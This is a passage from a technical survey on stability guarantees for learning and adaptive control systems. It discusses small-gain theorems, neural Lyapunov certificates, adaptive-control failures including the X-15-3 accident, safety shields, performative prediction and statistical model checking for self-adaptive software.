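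The waiting time can also be an average, so two switches may come close together if longer stays make up for them. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits this idea to Morse and Hespanha. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) describes how to calculate an average long enough to guarantee stability from the Lyapunov functions of the separate modes, provided those functions are compatible. In the example, V_N and V_H are compatible because neither exceeds 32 times the other, and any long-run average above five steps is enough.

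For Znn, a minimum waiting time conflicts with the claim that the site switches within 1 second. If the site has to wait six seconds and the load crosses 5,000 twice in that time, the wrong version keeps running. Engineers could instead design both versions to cope with loads between 4,500 and 5,500, and switch up only at 5,500 and down only at 4,500, so that small fluctuations cause no switches. However, this would change all three claims, because the normal version would need evidence up to 5,500, the high-load version would need it from 4,500, and the switching thresholds would be different. Larger fluctuations could still cause rapid switching.

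The versions of a real site would probably also settle at different response times, so a site that keeps switching between versions can't converge to either time. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) gives an example with three modes that share the same dynamics but have different resting points. It calculates a bounded region that captures the state however quickly the system switches. This guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it comes to rest.

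### The small-gain theorem

The versions of a site take turns, but a large system also has parts that run at the same time and affect each other. The main method for certifying these separately is the small-gain theorem. Each part i has its own state and its own function V_i. The theorem lets other parts push V_i up, but only by a limited amount:

V_i(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ·Vⱼ + ψ·|dᵢ|.

Here γᵢⱼ is the gain from part j to part i, and γᵢᵢ is the share of its own deviation that part i keeps from one step to the next. The last term bounds the effect of an outside disturbance dᵢ. If the gains in each row add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε > 0, the whole system is stable.

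Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give a short proof. Let V be the largest of all the V_i. No Vⱼ is larger than V, so the sum on the right is at most (1 − ε)·V. This holds for every part, including whichever one has the largest value at the next step. Repeating the step gives

V(t) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ·V(0) + (ψ/ε)·max |d|,

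which yields input-to-state stability for the whole system. The bound contains no count of the parts, so it is the same for five parts as for five thousand.

Suppose two online services share a database, and each has a learned controller. At every step, each service keeps 0.5 of its own deviation and picks up 0.4 of the other's. These factors add up to 0.9 for each service, so the larger deviation falls by at least 10% per step.

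Now a learning update makes both controllers more sensitive to the database, and the gain between the services rises to 0.6. Each row adds up to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the theorem no longer applies. If the inequalities are exact, two equal deviations grow by 10% per step. Each service on its own still halves its deviation at every step, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

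If only one of the controllers gets the update, its row adds up to 1.1 and the other stays at 0.9. The simple test fails, but the system is still stable because a deviation shrinks each time it goes round the loop. A constant deviation of 1 in the updated service can hold the other at 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and a constant deviation of 1 in the other can hold the updated service at 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2. The round trip multiplies a deviation by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so it dies out. This factor was 0.64 before any update and is 1.44 after both. The theorem is named for its requirement that the gain round the loop be small.

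Dividing the updated service's V by 1.225 also makes the proof work again, because it brings both row sums to about 0.99, but a deviation may now take about 70 steps to halve, compared with 7 before. Either team could therefore have safely updated its controller alone, but the two updates together exceed the available margin, and neither team can discover this by checking only its own service.

### Neural certificates for cars, drones and power grids

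Zhou and colleagues use the theorem to certify learned controllers for string stability, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from part to part. Without string stability, a small change of speed at the front of a line of cars can become a stop-and-go wave further back.

Each part's V_i is a small neural network. Training also chooses the gains and rescales each row of gains to sum to 1 − ε. The small-gain condition then holds by construction, so training only has to find functions and controllers that satisfy the inequality for each part. A verifier then checks each part together with its neighbours over a bounded region.

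In one simulation, the researchers disturbed a line of cars with a slow wave in speed and measured the largest ratio between one car's speed variation and that of the car in front. The original controller, trained with reinforcement learning, had a ratio of 1.001 with a 4 m/s wave and 4.6 with a 7 m/s wave. The certified controller stayed at 0.993 in both cases. An engineer who tested only the smaller wave would have had little reason to worry about the original controller.

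| Network | Parts | Full training and verification | With shared certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 10 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Line of cars | 50 | unfinished after 4 hours | 18 minutes |
| Drone formation | 6 | unfinished after 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Drone formation | 20 | unfinished after 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Microgrid | 10 | unfinished after 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Microgrid | 50 | unfinished after 4 hours | 18 minutes |

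The times in the last column hardly change with the number of parts, because parts with the same dynamics and equivalent connections can share one certificate, and the verifier checks only one of those parts. The line of 50 cars relies on this sharing, but some of the cars have human drivers, and identical reactions are much less plausible for two people than for two copies of a controller.

The plant model is a neural network, so the inequality includes a margin for its errors. The researchers measure the largest error on a grid of states and add an allowance for the gaps between grid points. The allowance depends on a limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change, which they assume is known from physics.

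### Thousands of parts with known connections

In *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025) certify the stability of networks of 1,000 to 2,047 parts. They record a single run of between 10 and 150 samples for each part. An optimisation program then finds a quadratic V_i and a controller directly from the data, in less than a second per part. The computation grows in proportion to the number of parts, so 1,000 different parts would take one computer less than 17 minutes.

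In continuous time, the sum of the parts' Lyapunov functions V_i can serve as the Lyapunov function for the network. Each V_i would decrease at some rate on its own, but the other parts push it up. The network is stable if each part's own rate of decrease is greater than the total push it gives to the others.

In their main example, 1,000 rotating spacecraft all affect each other, with a coefficient of only 0.0001 for each connection. Each V_i falls at a rate of 0.1 on its own, and the connections reduce the guaranteed rate for the network to 0.0948. That is still well above zero, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of spacecraft, because each new one adds a connection to the sum and raises the bound on how strongly connections affect every other spacecraft. With the same individual certificates, the condition fails above 4,364 spacecraft. The network might still be stable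 beyond that, since the bound is conservative.

If the condition fails, the algorithm collects more data and tries again. More data may lead to better certificates but can't weaken the connections.

The guarantee covers every starting state, but it relies on controllers with unlimited force. The researchers simulate deviations as large as 25,000. If a spacecraft's second angular velocity is 25,000 and the others are zero, the formula for the first torque gives about 62 billion. A real spacecraft's torque limit can shrink the region of attraction, as with the website that ran out of servers. The method also assumes polynomial dynamics of a known maximum degree, and the experiments use error-free rates of change.

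This method assumes that the connections between the parts are known, but not how each part works internally. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) make the same assumption in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* to certify that a system is safe, meaning that it never enters a forbidden state. They also require each part to be monotone, meaning that a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. They certified a 50-part model of a gene network in 15 minutes, using 62 samples per part.

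Assuming that the connections are known is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers installed the lines. But software services can affect each other through connections that nobody designed, such as shared hardware, a shared database or users who give up on one service and try another. Measurements can miss such a connection, since two services on the same machine may barely affect each other until the machine runs out of memory.

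### When a part retrains or a new one joins

The inequality for a part depends on that part's dynamics, its own V_i and its neighbours' functions. If a part gets a new controller and the old V_i still works, engineers only need to recheck that part's inequality. If the new controller needs a new V_i, they also have to recheck the inequalities of the unchanged neighbours, because the new function appears in them.

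Zhou and colleagues prove that some changes need no new check. Suppose the next state depends linearly on a list of parameters and every V_i is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Then checking the same functions and gains at the corners of a set of parameter values covers the whole set, as with the website's range for a. The intended use is a neural model of the plant that engineers adapt to a new system by retraining only its last layer.

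This covers a closed set of changes, which can be hard to make large. If the last layer has 64 weights and each may vary within its own range, there are 2⁶⁴ corners to check. Engineers could instead use ten earlier versions of the layer as the corners, which takes only ten checks. But the resulting set has at most nine dimensions, so a newly trained layer will almost certainly fall outside it unless training keeps it inside.

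The version of the theorem for systems with controllers also requires the controller to stay the same while the plant changes. Retraining the last layer of a controller would fit the general theorem if the plant responded linearly to the control signal, but these controllers clip their output to a permitted range, which breaks the linearity. A controller that learns at every step creates another problem, because its learning rule becomes part of the loop.

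New parts are easy to add if they don't affect the old ones. When each car responds only to the car in front, adding cars at the back leaves all the earlier inequalities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues added five cars to a certified line of five, and verification took 61 seconds instead of 236. The total time fell by only 12%, because most of it was spent on training. For one drone joining a formation of three, the total time fell by about half, from 706 seconds to 360.

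If the newcomer does affect existing parts, their rows gain another term. The training method scales every row to add up to 1 − ε, which leaves only ε for newcomers. Engineers could reserve more. Suppose each part keeps 0.5 of its own deviation, and each neighbour adds at most 0.1. A part can then have up to four neighbours, with a row sum of 0.9. A fifth would bring the sum to 1, and the proof would fail. As long as the V_i stay the same, parts can swap neighbours at every step, because the largest V_i is a shared Lyapunov function for all the permitted arrangements. Newcomers can join too, although any deviation they bring counts as a disturbance.

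The condition that the V_i stay the same is essential. With V₁ = |x₁| and V₂ = |x₂|, N and H each pass the small-gain test if the engineer may rescale these functions. But N passes only if V₂ is weighted more than four times as heavily as V₁, and H passes only if V₁ is weighted more than four times as heavily as V₂, so no single scaling works for both.

Neural certificates have only recently begun to allow for changing connections. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) describes certificates for networks in which neighbours change, and reports no earlier ones that do this. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) extends the string-stability work to networks with communication delays.

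Adding a part can also require changes to every existing part. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) proves a small-gain theorem for safety and applies it to robots that move away from obstacles and from each other when they get too close. For n robots, the guarantee requires the obstacles to be more than 2·d_o + 2·(n + 1)·d_a apart, where d_o is the minimum distance between a robot and an obstacle and d_a is the minimum distance between robots. In the paper's simulation, these distances are 0.5 and 0.1, and the closest obstacles are 2.5 apart, so the guarantee covers at most six robots.

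But the controller settings also depend on n. The weight each robot gives to avoiding other robots, compared with avoiding obstacles, must be below 1/(n + 1). Wang and colleagues use a weight of 0.2 for three robots, where the limit is 0.25. If a fourth robot arrives, the limit drops to 0.2, so the existing weight is no longer below it. The robots might still avoid collisions, but someone would have to adjust all three original robots to keep the guarantee.

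## What changes when the system learns while it runs

An engineer who doesn't know how fast the excess load on a website grows can let the controller find its own gain during operation. Control theorists call this adaptive control, and it is the simplest case of learning inside the control loop. A stability proof then has to cover both the plant and the learning rule together. With one state variable, the proof takes only a few lines. The result seems to be what an open world needs, because it holds for every growth rate a, so nobody has to specify a range.

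### A proof without a range

In continuous time, the plant, the controller and the learning rule are

ẋ = a·x + u, u = −k·x, k̇ = γ·x².

The excess x grows by itself when a is above 0. The gain k rises whenever there is any excess, at a speed set by the learning rate γ. The closed loop therefore has two state variables, x and k. Take

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ),

where k* is any number larger than a. Its rate of change is

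V̇ = (a − k)·x² + (k − k*)·x² = −(k* − a)·x².

The changing gain k cancels out, and V falls whenever x isn't zero. Since V can't fall below zero, x and k stay bounded and the total of x² over all time is finite, which forces x to zero. The controller doesn't use a or k*. Only the proof needs k*, which must be larger than a, and such a number always exists, so the argument works for every a. The environment set E therefore contains every real number, whereas the proof in the earlier example, with a fixed gain of 1, covered values between 0.5 and 1.5.

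The proof does not limit how large the excess x grows before it shrinks. Along every trajectory, (k − a)² + γ·x² stays constant, where k is the gain. If γ = 1 and the loop starts with x = 1 and k = 0, then for a = 1 the excess peaks at 1.41 and the gain settles at 2.41. For a = 100, the excess peaks at about 100 and the gain settles at about 200. A real site would run out of servers long before reaching those values.

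The loop also doesn't learn the value of a. Learning stops once the excess is gone, which leaves the gain at 2.41, although any gain above 1 would have worked.

### How a small disturbance breaks it

With a constant disturbance d, the system becomes ẋ = (a − k)·x + d, and the rate of change of V becomes −(k* − a)·x² + d·x. This rate is positive when x lies between 0 and d/(k* − a), so V can rise while the excess is small, and the rise comes from growth in k.

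Once k is well above a, the excess stays close to d/(k − a). The learning rule then reads k̇ ≈ γ·d²/(k − a)², and its solution is

k ≈ a + (3γd²·t)^(1/3).

The gain grows forever, though more and more slowly. In the plant model used in the proof, this growth is harmless and even reduces the excess. But suppose the correction also passes through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each that are not in the proof's model. With a = 1, the loop with a fixed gain is then stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. If, for example, γ = 1 and d = 1, the gain reaches 16.2 after about 15.2³/3 ≈ 1,170 seconds, just under 20 minutes.

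Until then, the controller seems to keep improving to someone who watches only the excess, which is about 0.32 after 10 seconds, 0.15 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000. Then oscillations start. Because x² is never negative, they push the gain up faster, and the rule can never lower it. A fixed gain of 5 would have left an excess of 0.25 and stayed stable indefinitely.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. With d = 0.1, the failure takes a hundred times as long to appear, about 33 hours, so the system would pass any shorter test.

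The gain can grow without limit even when the disturbance fades to zero. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives an example with the same plant and learning rule. The state also fades to zero, but the gain keeps growing because x² fades too slowly for its total over time to be finite. With a learning rate of 10, the gain reaches a size of about 188 after 5,000 seconds.

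### The assumption behind the early proofs

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had stability proofs of this kind for a family of adaptive controllers. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the proofs shared an assumption that no physical system satisfies. The continuous-time proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags a control signal passes through before it affects the output. The discrete-time proofs assumed instead that the plant's delay was a known whole number of sampling periods.

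The number of lags matters because each one delays a sine wave by up to a quarter of a cycle. With one lag, a correction is never more than a quarter of a cycle late, so it always opposes the error to some extent, however high the gain. With three, it can be half a cycle late, and at a high enough gain it then amplifies the error. The example above has a relative degree of 1 without the actuator lags and 3 with them. If the assumption holds, every high gain is safe, so a proof doesn't have to restrict the gain that the system learns.

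In these controllers, a bounded error can change the learned parameters without limit. The controllers all multiply the error by another signal in the loop and add up the product over time. Suppose the error is A·sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal is b + c·sin(ωt). Their product oscillates, but it also has a constant part, ½·A·c·cos φ, whose running total grows in proportion to time. Rohrs and colleagues call the operation that turns errors into parameters an infinite-gain operator. The operation that turns errors into control signals also has infinite gain, because the controller multiplies the growing parameters by the same signal again.

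This can cause instability in two ways. If the plant delays the sine wave by half a cycle, the increasing response reinforces the wave until the loop gain passes 1 and every signal grows without bound. At other frequencies, the output may look settled while the parameters drift, as in the example, until the controller they define is unstable. A persistent disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, can cause this drift.

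For their simulations, Rohrs and colleagues chose an easy plant:

y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u.

Here s stands for differentiation. The designer knows about the first factor, a lag of one second, but has left out the second, which acts like two further lags of about a fifteenth of a second each, with almost no tendency to oscillate. The controller has two adjustable parameters, one for feedback and one for the target signal, and should make the output behave like that of a faster lag, 3/(s + 3).

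| Target signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin 16.1t | none | unstable, growing wave |
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 16.1t | unstable, growing wave |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 8t | unstable, drifting parameter |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | unstable, drifting parameter |

The plant delays a wave by exactly half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, and by much less at 8. In the first run, the system became unstable while both parameters were still well inside the stable range given by a linear analysis, so an alarm on the parameters would not have gone off. In the fourth run, the output appeared to settle, but the feedback parameter kept moving. It started at −0.65, and a fixed value would have been safe down to about −17.

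Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. The formula for k above gives the same relation. Filtering the measurements delays instability but doesn't prevent it, because a weaker disturbance causes the same drift more slowly.

### Replies and repairs

The paper annoyed many researchers in the field. In a 1983 report with the same title, Rohrs and colleagues had concluded that the existing algorithms couldn't be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the milder 1985 version, they accept these algorithms where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller that they know to be stable.

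In a commentary printed in the journal, Karl Johan Åström, an inventor of adaptive controllers, instead attributed the trouble to learning two parameters from data that can determine only one. A constant target gives one piece of information about the plant, so a whole curve of parameter pairs fits equally well, and disturbances push the pair along that curve. A sine-wave target with low enough frequency and large enough amplitude determines both parameters and stops the drift. Åström's common-sense rule is "don't fit a model to bad data", so when the normal target signal isn't informative enough, the system can add small test signals or stop adapting until better data arrive.

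This explains the drift better, and it also applies to other kinds of learner. In the website example, the target is always zero, so once the initial excess has gone, the controller learns only from the disturbance. But Rohrs and colleagues had already pointed out that the wave at 16.1 radians per second that destroyed their loop counts as informative by the usual measure. To cure the drift, the test signals must also have the right frequencies, and choosing those takes some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out. Even then, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small amount of disturbance or modelling error.

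Other repairs change the learning rule, most simply by capping the gain. With the two actuator lags, a cap of 7 keeps the example stable for every a up to 4, because the gain can only rise and must stop rising at or below 7. For a = 4.1, a gain of 7 is too high, and for a = 8 it is too low even without lags. An engineer who picks a cap is therefore still assuming a range for a.

Leakage makes the gain decay when nothing pushes it up:

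k̇ = γ·x² − σ·k.

With σ = 0.1 and the earlier values, the gain stops drifting and settles at 2.87. But the loop no longer keeps what it learned. If the disturbance disappears, the gain falls back until the plant is on the edge of instability. In the version without lags, the excess then settles at 0.32 instead of zero, so asymptotic stability is lost even in the case that the original proof covered.

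A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small. If the system in the example stops learning whenever the excess is below 0.2, the gain stops at 6 for d = 1. For d = 4, the gain would have to reach 21 before learning stopped, which is past the limit of 16.2. The width of the dead zone therefore has to be chosen using a bound on the disturbance.

Nguyen's own fix is a more refined form of leakage that trades tracking accuracy for tolerance of delay. In one example with very fast learning, a delay of 0.002 seconds makes the standard adaptive controller unstable. The modified controller tolerates 0.28 seconds, but its output settles at 1.5 when the target is 1. If the uncertainty is large enough to destabilise the plant, the proof also requires a known upper bound on that uncertainty.

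The method also stabilises the plant from Rohrs and colleagues, and the output settles at about 90% of a constant target. However, Nguyen calculates the right setting from the complete plant, including the two lags that the controller's design is supposed to leave out. Engineers can set ordinary leakage by trial and error, but this requires access to the real plant or a good simulation of it.

L1 adaptive control lets the estimates change very fast but sends the control signal through a low-pass filter, so that rapid changes in the estimates don't reach the plant. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the aim as guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation. The name refers to a measure of gain, and the proof requires that this gain, multiplied by a known bound on the unknown parameters, stays below 1, much as in the small-gain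 theorem.

In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) flew a small unmanned aircraft under L1 control and artificially added unmodelled dynamics, following the benchmark from the 1985 counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues. Lena Valavani, a co-author of the original paper, took part. The aircraft stayed stable and predictable. This is good evidence that the counterexample doesn't rule out adaptive control in general. It is weaker evidence about dynamics that nobody anticipated, since the team chose the ones it added.

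Engineers who certify expensive vehicles have remained cautious about adaptive control. Orr and VanZwieten write in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that many adaptive designs are infeasible for high-risk aerospace systems. For some designs, the stability analysis is intractable once the model is realistic, and for others engineers can't reconcile the analysis with the classical requirements a vehicle has to meet.

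### The loss of the X-15-3

Pilots flew aircraft with self-adjusting gains before any of these proofs existed. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. The third one built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It raised its gains as far as it could, monitored the control signal for oscillation at around half a cycle per second, and lowered the gains when oscillation appeared. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with ordinary controllers, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions change fastest.

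On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to yaw slowly to the right. It peaked at about 261,000 feet, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit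 cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt the flight in simulation. They combined a model of the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch and roll surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive. The adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the recorded flight, the wing-rocking wasn't excessive and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

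Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. The new controller completed the manoeuvre with the same fault, although its commands were at or near the actuator limits for long periods. They conclude that with such a controller "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have been safe.

The evidence for that sentence is one mission, simulated with and without one fault. The designers also knew the fault in advance. Their plant model contains a matrix Λ that represents a loss of control effectiveness, and the test changes one entry from 1 to 0.2. The proof relies on known actuator limits and a known bound on the adaptive parameters. It also uses a linear model around the planned path, and the controller's baseline gains come from ten points along that path. The test doesn't show how the controller would perform under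 a fault that Λ can't represent, or how far from the path it would still work.

The comparison also provides little evidence about adaptation itself. The modern design measures more variables, accounts for the coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, and has a well-tuned baseline controller underneath. Dydek and colleagues list all of these among the reasons for its success, but they don't report how the baseline would have performed alone. The simulation does show that a different control law could have survived this particular loss of effectiveness. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a later version of the study, is more cautious in its diagnosis and describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have" produced the instability.

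NASA's later analysis makes the broad claim harder to accept because it describes a different fault. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) point to combined failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft. According to Barshi and colleagues, Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and very likely couldn't recognise the problem. He had switched the main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and some of his later control inputs suggest he was reading it as if it were in the normal mode. Ground control kept reporting that the flight looked good, the last time 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

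In the simulation, by contrast, the sensors are perfect, a simple automatic controller replaces the pilot, and the damaged surface stays weak to the end. On the real flight, the electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. A proof about actuator effectiveness doesn't cover a misread display or a corrupted instrument.

In both accounts, the adaptive controller made things worse at the end. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the limit cycle. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. They describe two remedies, both outside the adaptive loop. They think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system when he switched to manual control, and they judge the flight very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

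### A shield around the learner

If an engineer can't prove much about what a learner will do, a small program called a shield, placed between the learner and the plant, can check each action and correct the bad ones. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) build a shield for robot arms in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*.

Their starting point is a classical adaptive controller from the 1980s, which works well when the arm's unknown properties enter its equations as simple coefficients, as masses do. Friction that sticks and slips doesn't fit that form. They therefore add a reinforcement learner that proposes corrections to the joint torques, a neural network that estimates the dynamics missing from the model, and a learned Lyapunov function

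V(x) = xᵀ·(L(x)·L(x)ᵀ + εI)·x,

where a network outputs the matrix L(x). Like the formula that Shi and colleagues use, this one keeps V positive whatever the network learns.

For an arm, the rate of change of V is a(x) + b(x)·τ, where τ is the list of torques, a(x) is the part that the torques don't affect, and b(x) is their leverage on V. The shield requires V to fall at a rate of at least αV, which is a single linear condition, b·τ ≤ c with c = −a − αV. If the learner's proposal τ₀ violates it, the shield applies the smallest correction that satisfies it:

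τ = τ₀ − max(0, b·τ₀ − c)/‖b‖² · b.

Suppose a = 1 in the model of the website plant, the excess is 2, V is x² and α is 1. V changes at the rate 2x·(x + u) = 8 + 4u, and this must be at most −4, so u must be −3 or lower. If the learner proposes −1, the shield changes it to −3. V falls even if the learner is badly trained or still learning.

V falls in the model, but it may not fall in the real system. If the true a is 1.5, the correction of −3 only holds V constant, and if a is 2, V rises. Cirrincione and Fagiolini add the usual margin for model error, L·δ, where L is the steepest slope of V and δ is the largest model error in the operating region. They estimate L at up to about 600, so a model error of 0.001 could make the decrease in V smaller by 0.6. The theorem also depends on the model's largest error, but training measures its average error.

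A second condition is that V must already be falling at the required rate wherever b is zero, because no torque from the shield can immediately affect V there. For an arm with n joints, these states generally form a surface with only n dimensions fewer than the whole state space. Close to that surface b is small, and the formula can give a very large torque. The theorem puts no limit on torque, so the formula may call for more than the motors can produce.

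The guarantee also holds only while the state stays in the operating region, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that a strong disturbance can push it out. Their constants only bound V between 0.001·|x|² and 100·|x|², so the state can in principle grow about 300-fold before it shrinks. From these bounds alone, with an operating region of radius 3, the arm would have to start within 0.01 of its resting point to be certain of staying inside. Using the actual V could give a much larger set of safe starting points, but someone would have to compute it.

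In tests on a two-jointed arm, the method reduced tracking error by 41% with normal friction and by 24% with aggressive friction. The learned V accounted for most of the gain.

The stability theorem assumes that V no longer changes. If V keeps training during operation, each update can raise the value assigned to the current state, as happened when a website alternated between two versions with different Lyapunov functions. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that training the learner and V together converges under idealised conditions, but they list five ways their implementation departs from those conditions.

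### When retraining changes the data

A learner that retrains every night instead of every second also has a feedback loop through its data. For example, a web shop forecasts tomorrow's load and rents servers to match. Faster pages attract more shoppers, so the load rises and the next forecast is higher. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that change what they predict and ask when repeated retraining converges.

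Their condition has three ingredients. Let s be the sensitivity of the environment, meaning that a change of one unit in the model's parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most s. Let β be a limit on how strongly the slope of the training loss reacts to a change in the data, and let m be the least curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best parameters. If

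s·β/m < 1,

every retraining brings the model closer to a unique resting point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least that factor each time. At or above 1, retraining can fail to settle, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples. The condition again limits the gain round a loop, which here consists of the environment's reaction and the learner's reaction to the new data.

For a forecast f that copies the latest average load, β/m is 1. If the load is 100 + 0.5·f, forecasts that start at 100 go to 150, 175 and 187.5, and approach 200. If the load is 100 + 1.1·f, they go to 210, 331 and 464, and keep growing.

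A forecast can also push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a published traffic forecast sends drivers to other roads. If a forecast of f leads to traffic of 210 − 1.1·f, a forecast of 110 leads to traffic of 89. Using each result as the next forecast then gives 112, 87 and 115, with growing swings around 100. If the forecast moves only halfway towards the new data each time, it settles near 100, going from 110 to 99.5 and then 100.03. Smaller steps don't help the shop with a sensitivity of 1.1, whose forecasts would still grow, only more slowly.

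At the resting point, the model fits the data that it produces. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this from being the best model to deploy, because another model might produce data that are easier to predict. The theorem also needs a loss with curvature everywhere, which a neural network's training loss generally lacks, and an environment that reacts only to the current model.

Someone has to know a limit on the sensitivity s, just as someone had to know the range of a before. The shop can estimate s from its own history. When the forecast rose from 100 to 150, the load rose by 25, which gives an s of 0.5. This estimate applies only to forecasts between 100 and 150. If a forecast of 180 makes the site fast enough for a price-comparison service to start sending it customers, s may jump above 1.

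## Statistical guarantees for self-adaptive software and the effect of drift

The stability conditions so far all need an equation for how one part of the loop reacts to another, which most self-adaptive software doesn't have. DeltaIoT, a test system widely used in this field, is a network of battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven. The sensors relay their readings by radio to a central gateway. The managing system can change how strongly each sensor transmits and how some of them divide their messages between two neighbours. Message loss depends on the weather, other wireless networks and how many people walk past the sensors. Engineers describe all this with a simulation that includes many random events and has no obvious resting point from which a Lyapunov function could measure a distance.

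The managing system keeps updating the simulation with new measurements of interference and traffic, which makes it a runtime model. In every cycle, the managing system simulates the available configurations, called adaptation options, and picks the one with the best estimated result.

The usual tool for this is statistical model checking. The checker runs the simulation many times with one configuration, counts how often a message gets lost, and reports an interval with a confidence level, such as 12% ± 1% with 90% confidence. Sampling takes less time than exhaustive model checking but gives a weaker guarantee, and it still requires a lot of computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 runs are enough for an interval of ± 1% with 90% confidence. Checking 4,096 configurations this way would take about 61 million runs per cycle, although practical tools can often stop earlier.

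This guarantee applies to the model, for one configuration under current conditions. Stability depends on what happens over many cycles, when each choice can change the conditions for the next. This feedback matters little in DeltaIoT, because radio settings don't affect the weather. But a website's speed affects how shoppers behave, so the same kind of guarantee for a web shop leaves out the part of the loop that could make it unstable.

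### Letting a learner narrow the options

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, study the common shortcut of using machine learning to reduce the number of configurations a system has to check. A linear regression predicts packet loss (the percentage of messages lost) for all 4,096 configurations of a DeltaIoT network. The managing system discards those with high predicted loss, simulates the rest and picks the one with the lowest estimated loss. The paper examines how much worse this choice can be than the best of all 4,096.

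They begin with the regression's own error. Let r be its mean squared error on new data and r_e its mean squared error on the training data. A theorem from learning theory states that, with probability at least 1 − η, the two differ by at most

δ = U²·√ν, where ν = [d·(ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)]/m.

U is the largest possible packet loss, 100%, and m is the number of training examples. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the learner is. For a linear regression, d is the number of inputs plus one, which is 86 here. The training examples come from simulation, so each may be off by up to κ, the checker's error in percentage points. This raises the allowance to δ′ = δ + 2Uκ.

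The managing system may also discard the best configuration by mistake, but this does little harm if another that is nearly as good survives. Suppose n configurations have a true loss within √r of the best one, the cut-off is C and the lowest prediction is B. Gheibi and colleagues estimate that each of the n survives with probability at least p = (C − B)/(2√r), so at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ or more. With √r = 5, a cut-off of 10, a lowest prediction of 7 and 25 near-best configurations, p is 0.3 and at least one almost certainly survives. If the cut-off drops to 8, p is 0.1 and the probability that at least one survives falls to 93%.

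Together, these steps give the theorem. The chosen configuration is worse than the best one by at most

√(r_e + δ′) + κ, with probability at least (1 − η)·(1 − α)²·(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

where 1 − α is the checker's confidence level. Without the learner, the corresponding figures would be κ and 1 − α.

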